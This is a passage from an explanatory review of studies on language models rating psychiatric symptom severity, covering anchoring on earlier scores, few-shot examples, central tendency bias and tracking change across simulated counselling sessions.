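|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
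| Most recent record | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Most similar record | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Student's own statistics | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Written patterns | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.36 | not tested |

A past record with its level attached helps far more than a summary of the same student's data. Choosing similar records instead of recent ones made little difference (at most 0.02). Similar records were slightly better for the three Qwen models, and recent ones were slightly better for GPT-4.1.

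The models may have mostly repeated the level in the example. Without examples, the smallest and largest Qwen models rated every case normal, while GPT-4.1 rated nearly all of them mild. With examples and each model's best settings, all four models reached a macro-F1 between 0.441 and 0.442, despite large differences in size and ability. Such similar scores would be expected if the models were all copying the same labels, but Feng and colleagues did not test this. They also did not include a carry-forward baseline, which would have shown how well copying alone works.

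Another result suggests that current behaviour did not strongly influence the forecasts. Feng and colleagues gradually extended the phone data from the first week into the second, up to the day of the questionnaire. The language models did best with only the first week, although more recent data should have improved forecasts that depended strongly on current behaviour. Feng and colleagues instead see this result as evidence that the models can forecast early.

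Models that Feng and colleagues trained on the students' data did better. A Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, scored 0.58, and logistic regression scored 0.50. These models, too, depended heavily on personal history. The training data contained the first 70 percent of each student's records, and the models received a code identifying the student, so they could learn each student's usual level. Without the code, the Transformer dropped to 0.29 and logistic regression to 0.25. Another network fell to 0.18, about the score for calling every case normal. Adding the code to a language model's prompt during fine-tuning raised or lowered its score by at most 0.06.

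For a clinic, the severe cases matter most. With their best settings, the language models found only 38 to 40 percent of them, while the Transformer found 49 percent. The Transformer's forecasts of a severe level were right 92 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent for the language models.

### Long histories without scores

More history does not necessarily help if it contains no scores. *BALMS* (Wu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict self-rated mood, stress or anxiety from three sets of phone and wearable data, two from students and one from 16 people with fitness trackers. The inputs the paper describes include weeks of sensor readings but no earlier ratings.

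Qwen2.5-14B's predictions got worse when a single prompt included a longer period of data. Selecting only the past days most similar to the target day worked better. With this method, a longer history reduced the MAE by about 29 percent for stress in the fitness-tracker data and about 9 percent for anxiety in one of the student groups. Even so, most models without task-specific training did no better than always predicting the average rating in the training data. For anxiety, rated from 0 to 6, predicting the average gave an MAE of 0.80, and the best result in the main comparison was 0.81.

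These results resemble those of the BPRS study, where the extra transcripts did not help, although sensor readings are much harder for a language model to interpret than interviews.

### A baseline score in a question about change

A person's own earlier score can also lead a model to report that nothing has changed. In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a student's earlier depression or anxiety score, along with phone and wearable data from the two weeks before that assessment and the two weeks before another at least 50 days later. The model had to classify the later score as lower, the same or higher. Ji and colleagues tested this on 124 students from the GLOBEM dataset and 40 from the same Dartmouth project that Feng and colleagues used.

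In three of the four tests, GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt had exactly the same scores on all four measures that Ji and colleagues report as a baseline that always answers "stable". For depression in GLOBEM, both had an accuracy of 0.45 and a macro-F1 of 0.21. The model almost certainly answered "stable" nearly every time, which amounts to carrying the old score forward. Four prompts adapted from earlier studies included the same earlier score but did not produce this pattern. They led to more predictions of change, but their accuracy for depression in GLOBEM was lower, at 0.29 to 0.34.

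Ji and colleagues did better by dividing the task into steps. They first used separate prompts to compare sleep, activity, movement between places and phone use in the two periods, leaving out the earlier score. They then used another prompt to combine these comparisons with the score, and a final one to estimate the change on the questionnaire. This raised accuracy to 0.56 and macro-F1 to 0.46 for depression in GLOBEM. For anxiety in the same group, accuracy was only 0.45, compared with 0.42 for always answering "stable".

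The depression prompts told the model to treat even partial easing of symptoms as improvement, which may explain some of the gain if many students did improve. Ji and colleagues also included the earlier score in every version of the system, so their experiments show that how the model uses the score matters, but they don't test whether including it helps.

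## Adding scored examples from other patients

A clinic with no earlier score for a patient can still put scored examples from other patients in the prompt. Suppose a woman at the young man's clinic said she felt low most evenings but still enjoyed seeing friends, and the rater gave her a 3 for depression. In his prompt, her interview and score would show the model what an answer should look like and how strictly this clinic uses the scale. They might also hint at which evidence counts, in this case that enjoying company keeps the score down.

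A written rubric can supply much of the same information as a scored example. This woman would probably score 3 under the BPRS manual's level descriptions anyway. Her example adds information only if the rubric is vague or the clinic's raters depart from it, and it also includes any mistake the rater made that day.

### Learning without training

A language model generates text one piece at a time. It uses its weights, which are numbers set during training, to calculate the probability of each possible next piece from everything in the prompt. Adding scored examples to the prompt changes these probabilities but not the weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Its effect ends with the request, so the clinic has to send the examples again for every new patient. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect lasts across requests.

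Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made the technique widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, but models soon proved to use examples differently from a trainee rater. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao and colleagues showed that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples or appeared near the end of the prompt. Reordering the examples in a sentiment test could move accuracy from near chance to above 90 percent. Min and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy barely fell when they replaced the correct labels with random ones, so those models were learning the format and the topic more than the link between a case and its label. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that larger models followed deliberately reversed labels, which smaller models largely ignored. A current model is therefore more likely to pick up a clinic's scoring habits, including its errors.

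This research is now old, and most of it concerns short, non-clinical texts, but the two label biases are still worth checking for. If five of six examples are mild cases, a model may lean towards mild ratings, and if the last example is severe, it may lean towards severe ones. A clinic can shuffle the examples and include equal numbers at each level, but a balanced set misrepresents a clinic where most patients have few symptoms.

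### Severity ratings with and without examples

Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o six scored notes as examples alongside a detailed rubric. The examples made almost no difference, with a kappa of 0.84 with them and 0.85 without. On the 22 real notes with unanimous scores, kappa was 0.90 with the examples and 0.88 without. Li and colleagues did not test these differences formally. They suggest that the rubric alone may have brought the model close to the highest agreement possible, given that psychiatrists disagree with each other.

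Their choice of examples may also have limited the benefit. Using only notes on which the psychiatrists agreed keeps obvious errors out of the prompt, but it leaves out the borderline notes, where a rater most needs guidance.

A much larger test used recordings of 1,437 people who responded to the World Trade Center attack. The participants had answered on-screen questions aloud, for seven and a half minutes on average. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to estimate each person's score on a post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) questionnaire with a range of 17 to 85. The few-shot prompt added three transcripts from other participants, with scores at the 25th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The table gives each model's correlation with the questionnaire and its MAE in points.

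| Model | Correlation, zero-shot | Correlation, three examples | MAE, zero-shot | MAE, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.147 | 0.346 | 31.79 | 15.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 0.426 | 0.430 | 10.95 | 15.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, instruct | 0.426 | 0.361 | 13.80 | 14.69 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.366 | 0.310 | 10.03 | 11.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.368 | 0.319 | 11.45 | 19.58 |
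| GPT-4o mini | 0.331 | 0.301 | 13.66 | 22.75 |
| o3-mini | 0.383 | 0.350 | 8.81 | 10.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.441 | 0.475 or 0.438 | 7.89 | 7.95 |

Only the base version of Llama clearly improved with examples. Its developers had not trained it to follow instructions, so it probably needed the examples to identify the task. Every other model in the table had a larger average error with examples than without. It is unclear whether the examples helped GPT-5 rank people by severity, because Kaliosis and colleagues report two different correlations for the same test.

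The examples distorted the level and spread of the scores much more than their order. When Kaliosis and colleagues rescaled each model's predictions to match the mean and standard deviation of the real scores, the instruct version of Llama 70B had an MAE of 8.25 without examples and 8.22 with them. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 9.23 and 9.37, although they had differed by 9 points before rescaling. One of the three examples was at the 90th percentile, which may have made high scores look more common than they are. This would be another case of frequency bias, but Kaliosis and colleagues did not test for it.

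A plain description of the score distribution worked better. In one version of the task, Kaliosis and colleagues had Llama 70B estimate the total directly and told it that most people score between 17 and 30 and that scores above 50 are rare. Without any examples, this description cut the MAE from 11.02 to 7.80 but barely changed the correlation (0.443 to 0.452). Adding three examples raised the correlation to 0.478 but also raised the MAE to 9.18.

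Definitions and reasoning helped more reliably than examples. When Llama 70B rated four groups of PTSD symptoms separately, short definitions of the groups lowered its MAE from 13.91 to 10.95. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model works before it answers. Raising it from low to high lowered the MAE from 9.56 to 8.23 for o3-mini and from 8.18 to 7.72 for GPT-5. Telling models to think step by step had mixed effects.

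Human raters in the same study had far more examples to learn from. Two graduate students in clinical psychology practised on 70 interviews and saw the true score after each one. Their ratings of 187 further interviews correlated at 0.44 with the questionnaire, compared with 0.59 for GPT-5. Some of what determines a questionnaire score may not be in a short recording, however many examples the rater has seen.

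### Examples that move the threshold

Examples do seem to help when hospital staff describe symptoms in their own way. In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* (2026), Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues tested 11 open models on Spanish-language records from a psychiatric hospital in Colombia. The models answered yes or no to whether a document mentioned a given symptom or other psychiatric concept, across 358 documents and 109 concepts. Detecting mentions is an easier task to define than rating severity. The few-shot prompt included up to five phrases that clinicians had marked as mentions of the concept in other documents.

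Macro-F1, here the average F1 over the 109 concepts, rose for nine of the 11 models. The mean across models rose from 0.42 to 0.51, and the best model, Mistral-small, improved from 0.60 to 0.74. Some of the largest gains were for "low energy", "hyperverbosity" and "poor insight", which clinicians can describe in many ways.

But the right answer for every example phrase was yes. With examples, ten of the 11 models found a larger share of the true mentions, and some of them also raised many more false alarms. Mistral-nemo found 88 percent of mentions, up from 53 percent, but the share of its positive answers that were correct fell from 49 to 26 percent, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.46 to 0.37. A bias towards frequent labels would produce this pattern, but confirming that explanation would require a test with negative examples.

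DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar shift in research interviews about depression. Xian, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment*, tested it on an English dataset with Chinese examples and on a Chinese dataset with English examples, each taken from the other dataset. They used the AUROC to measure how well the model ranked people by risk. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with depression gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

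Adding examples from a different population barely changed how well the model told people with and without depression apart. The AUROC stayed at 0.83 in English and went from 0.98 to 0.99 in Chinese. But the examples shifted the threshold, making the model more likely to label people as depressed. In English, it caught 69 percent of people with depression, up from 59 percent. In Chinese, it already caught all of them without examples, but the share of healthy people it labelled as depressed rose from 23 to 38 percent.

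Without examples, DeepSeek-V3 did poorly at rating severity. In the English interviews, it identified 1 percent of the mild cases and none of the moderate or severe ones. Its accuracy for severe depression was 0.92 because only 18 of the 219 interviews were severe, and a model that never assigns that label is right about all the others. The AUROC for severe cases was 0.77, so the model's probabilities contained information about severity that was missing from its final labels. Xian and colleagues' published prompt template lists the labels without defining them. A rubric might have helped a good deal, but they report no severity results with level definitions or with examples.

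### Predicting outcomes from health records

The largest comparison of prompting methods comes from intensive care, where the task is to predict an event rather than rate symptoms. In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) used records from a Boston hospital to predict seven outcomes, including death in hospital, sepsis and readmission within 30 days. They turned each patient's diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results into text for the language models. For comparison, they trained six traditional machine-learning models on 6,600 patients' records.

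Wang and colleagues tried examples and three other prompting strategies with six language models. Examples did best of the four, but they beat direct prompting in only 41 of at least 126 comparisons (six models, seven outcomes and three metrics), or a third at most. They beat it in 18 of 42 AUROC comparisons in the older of the two datasets.

Adding examples produced the clearest gains for readmission, where there was the most room to improve. Gemini-2-Pro had an AUROC of 0.485 with direct prompting, no better than guessing, and examples raised it by 0.077. Logistic regression scored 0.733. No prompting strategy brought a language model past the traditional models on any outcome, except that Gemini-2-Flash with direct prompting narrowly beat the best traditional model on one metric for early admission to intensive care.

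Two 2026 studies had similar results, though neither shows what the newest models can do. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, Maliha and Kabir (2026) gave unspecified versions of GPT and Gemini up to 15 examples for diagnosing heart disease. A language model had written the descriptions from real patient data. Gemini's accuracy rose from 60 to 80 percent and GPT's from 67 to 73 percent, while a random forest, a traditional method, reached 93 percent on a larger test set.

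These figures are very rough because the language models were tested on only 30 patients. Gemini's reported scores imply that without examples it missed one of the 15 people with heart disease and wrongly flagged 11 of the 15 people without it, while with 15 examples it missed five and wrongly flagged only one. The prompt with examples was more accurate overall, but it would be worse for a clinic that wanted to catch every case.

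The other study trained a model on records from many patients instead of using them as examples in a prompt. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes fine-tuning gpt-oss-120B on earlier notes paired with outcomes recorded in later notes. The fine-tuned model slightly outperformed GPT-5 on the same benchmark. Fine-tuning also had the larger effect in the Colombian records, where it brought all 11 models to a macro-F1 between 0.75 and 0.86.

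### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Human raters who are unsure tend to avoid the highest and lowest scores, which is called central tendency bias. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in language models that scored drawings instead of interviews. The drawings came from the clock drawing test, a screen for cognitive impairment in which a person draws a clock face showing ten past eleven. Scores run from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and the test set of 597 real drawings had about 100 at each score.

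GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92 percent of the drawings, but it often avoided the lowest and highest scores. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that humans scored 5. Scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were even more compressed toward the middle of the scale.

Some errors towards the middle are unavoidable, since any error on a drawing that deserves a 0 has to be too high. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on scored drawings. Errors towards the middle made up 34 percent of GPT-5's ratings and 26 percent of the trained model's, so GPT-5 had a moderate additional tendency to err in that direction.

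They then changed the prompt in two ways. One version added 30 scored drawings, five for each level. The other removed all medical wording, in case it was making the model cautious.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | MAE | Correct when the true score is 0 | Correct when the true score is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Rubric and 30 examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Rubric without medical wording | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

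Examples only partly reduced the bias. They reduced it much more at the top of the scale than at the bottom, where missed impairment matters most. Removing the medical wording made scoring worse.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bias is a tendency of the models, not a failure to see what is in the drawing. They point out that GPT-5 did not avoid the top score, since it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved one, which suggests that it could hardly tell the two levels apart. If so, the examples may have helped by showing where these particular raters drew the line between a 4 and a 5.

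If the bias carries over to symptom scales, it would understate change even when the prompt contains no patient history. Someone who went from one end of a six-level scale to the other would appear to move from 1 to 4, three points instead of five. Whether the bias carries over is uncertain. The models that rated psychosis risk in AMP-SCZ scored too high at the low end, which is consistent with the bias, but drawings and interviews are very different.

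Rescaling can restore the missing extremes if the clinic knows the true distribution of scores, but it increases the error. GPT-5's ratings in the PTSD study had a correlation of 0.44 with the reference. At that correlation, squared error is lowest when the standard deviation of the ratings is 0.44 times that of the real scores. Stretching the ratings from there to the full spread raises the RMSE from 0.90 to 1.06 standard deviations, slightly worse than giving everyone the average score. GPT-5's actual MAE rose from 7.89 to 8.49 after rescaling. The larger error may be acceptable to a clinic that needs to spot its most severe patients.

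### When examples are worth the trouble

When a scale is established and has clear level descriptions, and the model follows instructions well, it makes sense to start with the rubric. The depression notes and the PTSD recordings both support this. Examples are easier to justify when the scale is unfamiliar, when staff use local expressions, or when raters make a distinction that the rubric leaves vague, as they may have done between a 4 and a 5 in the clock drawings. Examples also cost more to run. When Xian and colleagues added them to the English interviews, the total price rose from 8 cents to $1.68 and the running time tripled.

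A clinic can test the effect of examples by scoring a few dozen of its own patients with both prompts, then comparing the order of the ratings and their average level separately. If only the level changes, a sentence about the usual range of scores may work as well and keep the prompt shorter. If the order improves, the model is learning something about the symptoms from the examples.

With hundreds of scored patients, training a small model on their scores and averaging its predictions with a large model's is a better use of the data than choosing three patients for a prompt. Kaliosis and colleagues averaged GPT-5's predictions with those of a small language model that earlier researchers had trained on questionnaire scores. The small model alone had a correlation of 0.42 with the questionnaire, GPT-5 with symptom definitions reached 0.52, and the average of a GPT-5 estimate and the small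 model's reached 0.57.

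## Detecting improvement and worsening across sessions

A clinic that rates the young man in March and again in September mainly wants to know whether he is getting better. An estimated change is one rating minus another, so it contains the errors of both. Suppose his true BPRS total falls from 50 to 38. One model rates him 53 and then 35. The first rating is 3 points too high and the second is 3 points too low, so the estimated fall is 18 points instead of 12. Another model rates him 45 and then 33. These ratings are less accurate, but both are 5 points too low, so the errors cancel and the estimated fall is correct.

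If the errors at the two visits have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ, the error of the estimated change has a standard deviation of

s × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If the ratings from two sessions each have a standard error of s, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the change in score between the sessions has a standard error of s√(2(1 − ρ)). When the errors are uncorrelated, this is about 1.4 times s, as in the reliable change index. The change has a smaller standard error than a single rating only if ρ is above 0.5.

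Language models that rated real diaries also tracked changes within a person less well than differences between people. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), 108 adults recorded about a minute of speech a day for two to three weeks. Six language models scored each transcript for five kinds of psychological problem, and the researchers compared the models' average score with the participants' own daily questionnaires. The correlation averaged 0.42 for differences between people and 0.28 for one person's day-to-day changes. For negative emotions, the easiest problem to detect, the figures were 0.61 and 0.43. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because each daily score comes from a single diary of about 120 words, while a person's average comes from about 15 diaries.

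### Measures of change

The most detailed test of tracking uses synthetic data. In September 2026, Li, He and Wu released LongCounsel-8, the benchmark of simulated counselling courses mentioned in earlier sections, with several measures of change. An invented client with five PHQ-8 totals illustrates the main ones:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
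| True total | 13 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Model | 12 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The model's ratings look good one at a time, with an average error of 1.6 points. But its estimated changes are +1, −1, −1 and −1, while the true changes are −1, +2, −6 and +1, so it misses by 2, 3, 5 and 2 points. The average miss, 3.0, is its change error. A baseline that always reports no change would miss by 1, 2, 6 and 1 points, for a change error of 2.5.

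Direction accuracy is the share of large true changes, of five points or more, for which the estimate moves in the right direction. The client has one such change, a fall from 14 to 8. The model's total falls from 12 to 11 at the same time, which counts as correct. Crossing detection is the share of true crossings of the cutoff of 10 for which the estimate crosses in the same direction between the same two sessions. The model misses the client's drop below the cutoff because its total stays above 10.

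Direction accuracy does not depend on the size of the estimated change, so halving every estimate would not affect it. Neither direction accuracy nor crossing detection counts false alarms about clients who stayed the same. Change error does count them, but a method can lower it by keeping its estimates of change small. A method can therefore score well on one measure and be of little use for monitoring.

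Comparing neighbouring sessions can also miss slow change. *The Duration-Adjusted Reliable Change Index* (Helmich, 2024) describes a patient whose score falls by 12, 9 and 11 points in successive weeks. No single fall reaches a threshold of 15, but they total 32 points. Li, He and Wu therefore also classify whole courses. A course is improving if its last score is at least five points below its first, and worsening if it is at least five points above. It is fluctuating if the first and last scores differ by less than five points but the scores in the course span five points or more. Otherwise it is stable.

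### Building the synthetic courses

Public collections of real counselling rarely include a depression score for every session, so Li, He and Wu simulated 7,749 courses of five sessions each. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GPT-5.6 Luna each generated 3,690 courses, and GPT-5.4-mini generated 369. The same researchers had introduced the Qwen courses, known as CounselArc, a few months earlier in *EmoTrack* (Wu, Li and He, 2026).

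Each course combines information from several real people. The client's background comes from a published counselling case. The severity comes from an observational study in which participants completed the PHQ-9 every three months for a year, giving five totals. For each total, the researchers found a respondent in a United States health survey with the same total and copied that person's first eight symptom scores. These eight scores are the simulated client's hidden state, and their sum is the reference rating.

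A language model then turned the scores into short descriptions of everyday experience that avoided the questionnaire's wording. In each session, one simulated speaker played the client and received five of these descriptions as cues for each symptom. Another played the counsellor and saw the conversation and some guidance for the session, but not the cues. They exchanged 20 turns each, with lengths modelled on real therapy transcripts. Afterwards the simulated client filled in the PHQ-8 five times, with the questions shuffled.

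Li, He and Wu used the average of those five questionnaires as the training label and tested against the hidden scores. The two differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average. The hidden score has no measurement error, unlike a real reference rating, so they know the exact size of every change.

### Nine configurations and the no-change baseline

All five methods use a trained predictor to produce the total, rather than asking a language model for it. In AIDA, a language model scores 23 features of the transcript, such as signs of particular symptoms and distorted thinking, and a linear regression converts the scores into a PHQ-8 total. In LMIQ, a language model fills in questionnaires about the transcript, and a random forest converts the answers. The other three (EnsemBERT, the method by Lau and colleagues, and the method by Milintsevich and colleagues) train a predictor on numerical representations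 of the text.

Li, He and Wu also ran EnsemBERT and the Lau method with a newer text encoder, and AIDA and LMIQ with the client's earlier sessions, bringing the total to nine configurations. The input to the versions with history was all transcripts up to and including the current one, joined together. It included no earlier scores, so these versions had none to copy or anchor on.

The table gives results for 738 test courses generated by Qwen. Session error is the MAE of single ratings.

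| Method | Session error | Change error | Direction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 3.22 | 3.22 | 0.76 |
| AIDA with history | 3.25 | 2.83 | 0.64 |
| LMIQ | 2.98 | 3.08 | 0.78 |
| LMIQ with history | 2.96 | 2.71 | 0.70 |
| Milintsevich | 2.70 | 3.25 | 0.83 |
| EnsemBERT | 2.91 | 3.47 | 0.72 |
| EnsemBERT, newer encoder | 2.75 | 3.10 | 0.75 |
| Lau | 2.62 | 3.08 | 0.82 |
| Lau, newer encoder | 2.59 | 3.06 | 0.83 |
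| Best baseline without transcripts | 3.90 | 2.48 | 0.56 |

Every method rated single sessions better than a constant guess, so the transcripts contain information about severity. But no method estimated changes as accurately as the baseline that assumes no change. Scores from neighbouring sessions differ by only 2.48 points on average, which is less than any method's error on a single session.

The ranking also depends on the measure. LMIQ with history had the lowest change error of the nine, but it got the direction of large changes wrong 30 percent of the time. The Lau method with the newer encoder had a higher change error but got the direction of large changes wrong only 17 percent of the time.

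Crossings of the cutoff were much harder to detect than the direction of large changes. No configuration caught more than 30 percent of upward crossings or 33 percent of downward ones in the Qwen courses, or more than 40 percent of either in the Luna courses. About two thirds of the sessions on either side of a crossing were within three points of the cutoff, and the methods placed only 53 to 64 percent of the sessions at a crossing on the correct side. Detecting a crossing requires placing both sessions on the correct side, so a method that consistently rates a client too high or too low will get one of them wrong, even if it estimates the change well.

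Estimates of change in individual symptoms were no better. The three configurations that scored symptoms separately missed each symptom's change by 0.46 to 0.51 points, while reporting no change would have missed it by 0.31. A method can therefore correctly report that a client improved without identifying which symptoms got better.

### How earlier transcripts shrink the estimates

Reading earlier sessions lowered the change error of both AIDA and LMIQ, but nearly every other measure of tracking got worse:

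| | AIDA | AIDA with history | LMIQ | LMIQ with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of estimated changes (true value 3.6) | 3.4 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Correlation with true changes | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Direction accuracy, large improvements | 0.776 | 0.587 | 0.788 | 0.670 |
| Direction accuracy, large worsening | 0.746 | 0.708 | 0.768 | 0.727 |
| Downward crossings detected | 0.249 | 0.087 | 0.254 | 0.104 |
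| Upward crossings detected | 0.205 | 0.136 | 0.222 | 0.113 |

When patient history was included, detected crossings of the cutoff fell by 34 to 65 percent. Of the 247 times a client dropped below the cutoff, AIDA caught about 62 without history and about 21 with it.

The change error fell because the estimated changes were smaller, even though they followed the true changes less closely than before. Multiplying the estimated changes without history by a constant would have worked better than adding history. For AIDA, a factor of 0.65 would reduce their standard deviation to 2.2, the same as with history. If average changes are close to zero, the published figures imply that the RMSE would then be about 3.6 points, compared with 3.8 with history. Direction accuracy would stay at 0.76 instead of falling to 0.64. The same calculation for LMIQ gives an RMSE of 3.4 points, compared with 3.6 with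 history.

The earlier weighting formula also predicts smaller changes, but not these extra errors of direction.

The average error of single ratings shows almost none of this, because history changed it by at most 0.03 points. Wu, Li and He break down session errors for the same 738 courses by kind of course, which shows where history made ratings more or less accurate.

| Kind of course (number) | AIDA | AIDA with history | LMIQ | LMIQ with history |
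|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (358) | 3.04 | 2.94 | 2.69 | 2.49 |
| Fluctuating (229) | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.21 | 3.26 |
| Improving (93) | 3.39 | 3.76 | 3.19 | 3.55 |
| Worsening (58) | 3.71 | 3.89 | 3.52 | 3.72 |

History made ratings more accurate for clients whose severity hardly changed, who made up almost half of the test set, and less accurate for everyone else. Accuracy fell most for clients who improved. EmoTrack, a model that uses learned gates to limit the influence of the previous session, also became slightly less accurate after changes of five points or more.

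The effect on whole courses was even larger. With history, 73 percent of fluctuating courses looked stable in AIDA's estimates, up from 38 percent without it, and 70 percent looked stable in LMIQ's, up from 41 percent. AIDA recognised 26 percent of improving courses without history and only 4 percent with it. LMIQ recognised 33 percent without history and 7 percent with it.

AIDA and LMIQ also had lower direction accuracy with history in the full set of Luna courses. In a smaller Luna test, where no client profile appeared in both training and testing, AIDA's direction accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.67 with history, but LMIQ's rose slightly, from 0.65 to 0.67. That test contained only 51 large changes, too few to establish whether history reduces direction accuracy.

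### Why improvements suffer more

When clients improved by a large amount, about seven points on average, AIDA estimated an average fall of 2.3 points without history and 0.4 with it. LMIQ estimated an average fall of 3.4 points without history and 1.2 with it. History reduced the estimates of large worsening less, from a rise of 2.0 points to 1.5 for AIDA and from 3.1 to 1.7 for LMIQ. Both methods badly underestimated large improvements even when they read only the current session, and adding history removed most of the improvement they had detected.

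Li, He and Wu suggest that symptoms described in earlier sessions keep the severity estimate high after the client has improved. A client who starts sleeping badly will probably mention it, which adds evidence of illness to the prompt. If their sleep later improves, they may stop talking about it, but the old complaints stay in the prompt. Unless the client says that the problem has gone, the prompt may contain little evidence of recovery.

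These averages fit a combination of ordinary shrinkage and an upward shift. The gap between the average estimates for worsening and improving clients fell to about 45 percent of its former size with both methods. The midpoint between the two averages rose by 0.7 points for AIDA and 0.4 for LMIQ, which would make improvements look smaller and offset some of the shrinkage for clients who got worse. This calculation assumes that the large improvements and the large worsening were similar in size.

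AIDA's results on the Luna courses also suggest an upward shift. With history, it recognised the direction of large worsening more often than without (0.80 versus 0.75), but that of large improvements much less often (0.51 versus 0.77). Shrinkage alone would not improve the detection of worsening. LMIQ became less accurate in both directions on these courses, especially for improvements.

One client in the Qwen test set is above the cutoff in session 4 and below it in session 5. EnsemBERT with the newer encoder rates each of the first four sessions 2 to 3 points too low. These errors are similar, so they largely cancel in the estimated changes. The method also places session 4 above the cutoff and session 5 below it, so it detects the improvement.

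AIDA with history is slightly more accurate on this client's individual sessions, but its estimate stays near 12 from session 2 onward while the true score changes. In session 5, the true total is below 10, so the estimate is at least about 2 points too high. A clinic using this estimate would still count the client as probably depressed. AIDA's change error for this client is more than four times that of EnsemBERT.

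How the methods used history may have contributed. By session 5, the current conversation made up only about a fifth of the joined transcripts. If the language model gave all the text similar weight when it scored features or filled in questionnaires, its answers would describe the whole course of sessions more than the client's current state. Marking the sessions clearly and asking about the latest one might reduce the problem.

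The final step of each method could also shrink the estimates, because regressions and random forests tend to predict values closer to the average when their inputs are less informative. A current language model that rates the client directly might use old transcripts better. But the experiment shows that removing earlier scores from the prompt is not enough to prevent shrinkage.

### What simulated clients leave out

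The simulated changes may be more erratic than real illness because the totals come from real questionnaires, which contain measurement error. With the retest reliability of 0.82 given earlier and a standard deviation of 5 points, error alone would produce differences between visits with a standard deviation of about 3.0 points. Changes in the Qwen courses have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so measurement error could account for about two thirds of the variance in the original changes.

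The simulated clients act out all of these changes, including those that were only noise in the original questionnaires. This does not make the benchmark's scoring wrong, because each conversation is supposed to match its new score. But it makes earlier sessions a poorer guide to current severity than they would be for patients whose true severity changes more slowly, so history might help more in a real clinic.

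According to *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*, England's national psychological therapy programme counts a change on the PHQ-9 as reliable only if it is at least six points. Some of the large changes in LongCounsel-8 would not meet this threshold.

The simulation also leaves out elapsed time. The simulated clients received notes about earlier sessions and could refer back to them, but the instructions to the simulated speakers gave only the order of the sessions, not the three months between scores. A real client who recovered in the spring might say so in the summer, and that remark would show that the old symptoms were over.

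The simulated conversations are reasonably realistic but can still be told apart from real ones. GPT-5.4 distinguished short excerpts from real therapy excerpts with 74 percent accuracy for the Qwen courses and 69 percent for the Luna courses, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For two older synthetic collections, the accuracy was 83 percent. Realistic language does not guarantee realistic symptoms. The close agreement between the hidden scores and the clients' questionnaires is also weak evidence of realism, because the simulated client answered the questionnaires using the same private cues that had guided the conversation.

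That agreement does not hold for the most severely ill clients. In Qwen sessions with a true total of at least 15, the questionnaires were 3.4 points too high on average. Methods trained on these questionnaires may learn to overrate severe depression, although this affects only about 8 percent of sessions. None of these limits explains why the same method tracked change worse when it was given more of a client's sessions, but they make the size of that effect in real patients uncertain.

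### Symptom scores from real notes during clozapine treatment

Matsumura, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying improvement of psychotic symptoms in clozapine-treated schizophrenia*, used the records of 30 psychiatric inpatients in Osaka who started clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatment. They extracted what the patients had said, as written down by their psychiatrists, from 5,275 notes. Three open-weight models then rated 18 BPRS items from 0 to 1 for each note, without seeing earlier notes or scores.

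Matsumura and colleagues averaged the ratings for a baseline period before clozapine and for each of three equal treatment phases, which lasted 39 days on average. Ratings from all three models fell significantly for anxiety, depressed mood, suspiciousness, hallucinations, disorganised thinking and unusual thoughts. Concern about physical health rose at first and then fell. This makes clinical sense because clozapine often causes tiredness and other side effects. Patients also used words such as "tired" and "sleepy" more often after starting it.

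The models therefore produced a plausible course of improvement without any history in the prompt. Whether they measured the improvement correctly is unknown, because human raters assessed the patients only around the start of treatment, on average eight days after the first dose. Even at baseline, all three models' ratings correlated significantly with the human ratings for only two of the six symptoms that later improved, namely hallucinations and disorganised thinking.

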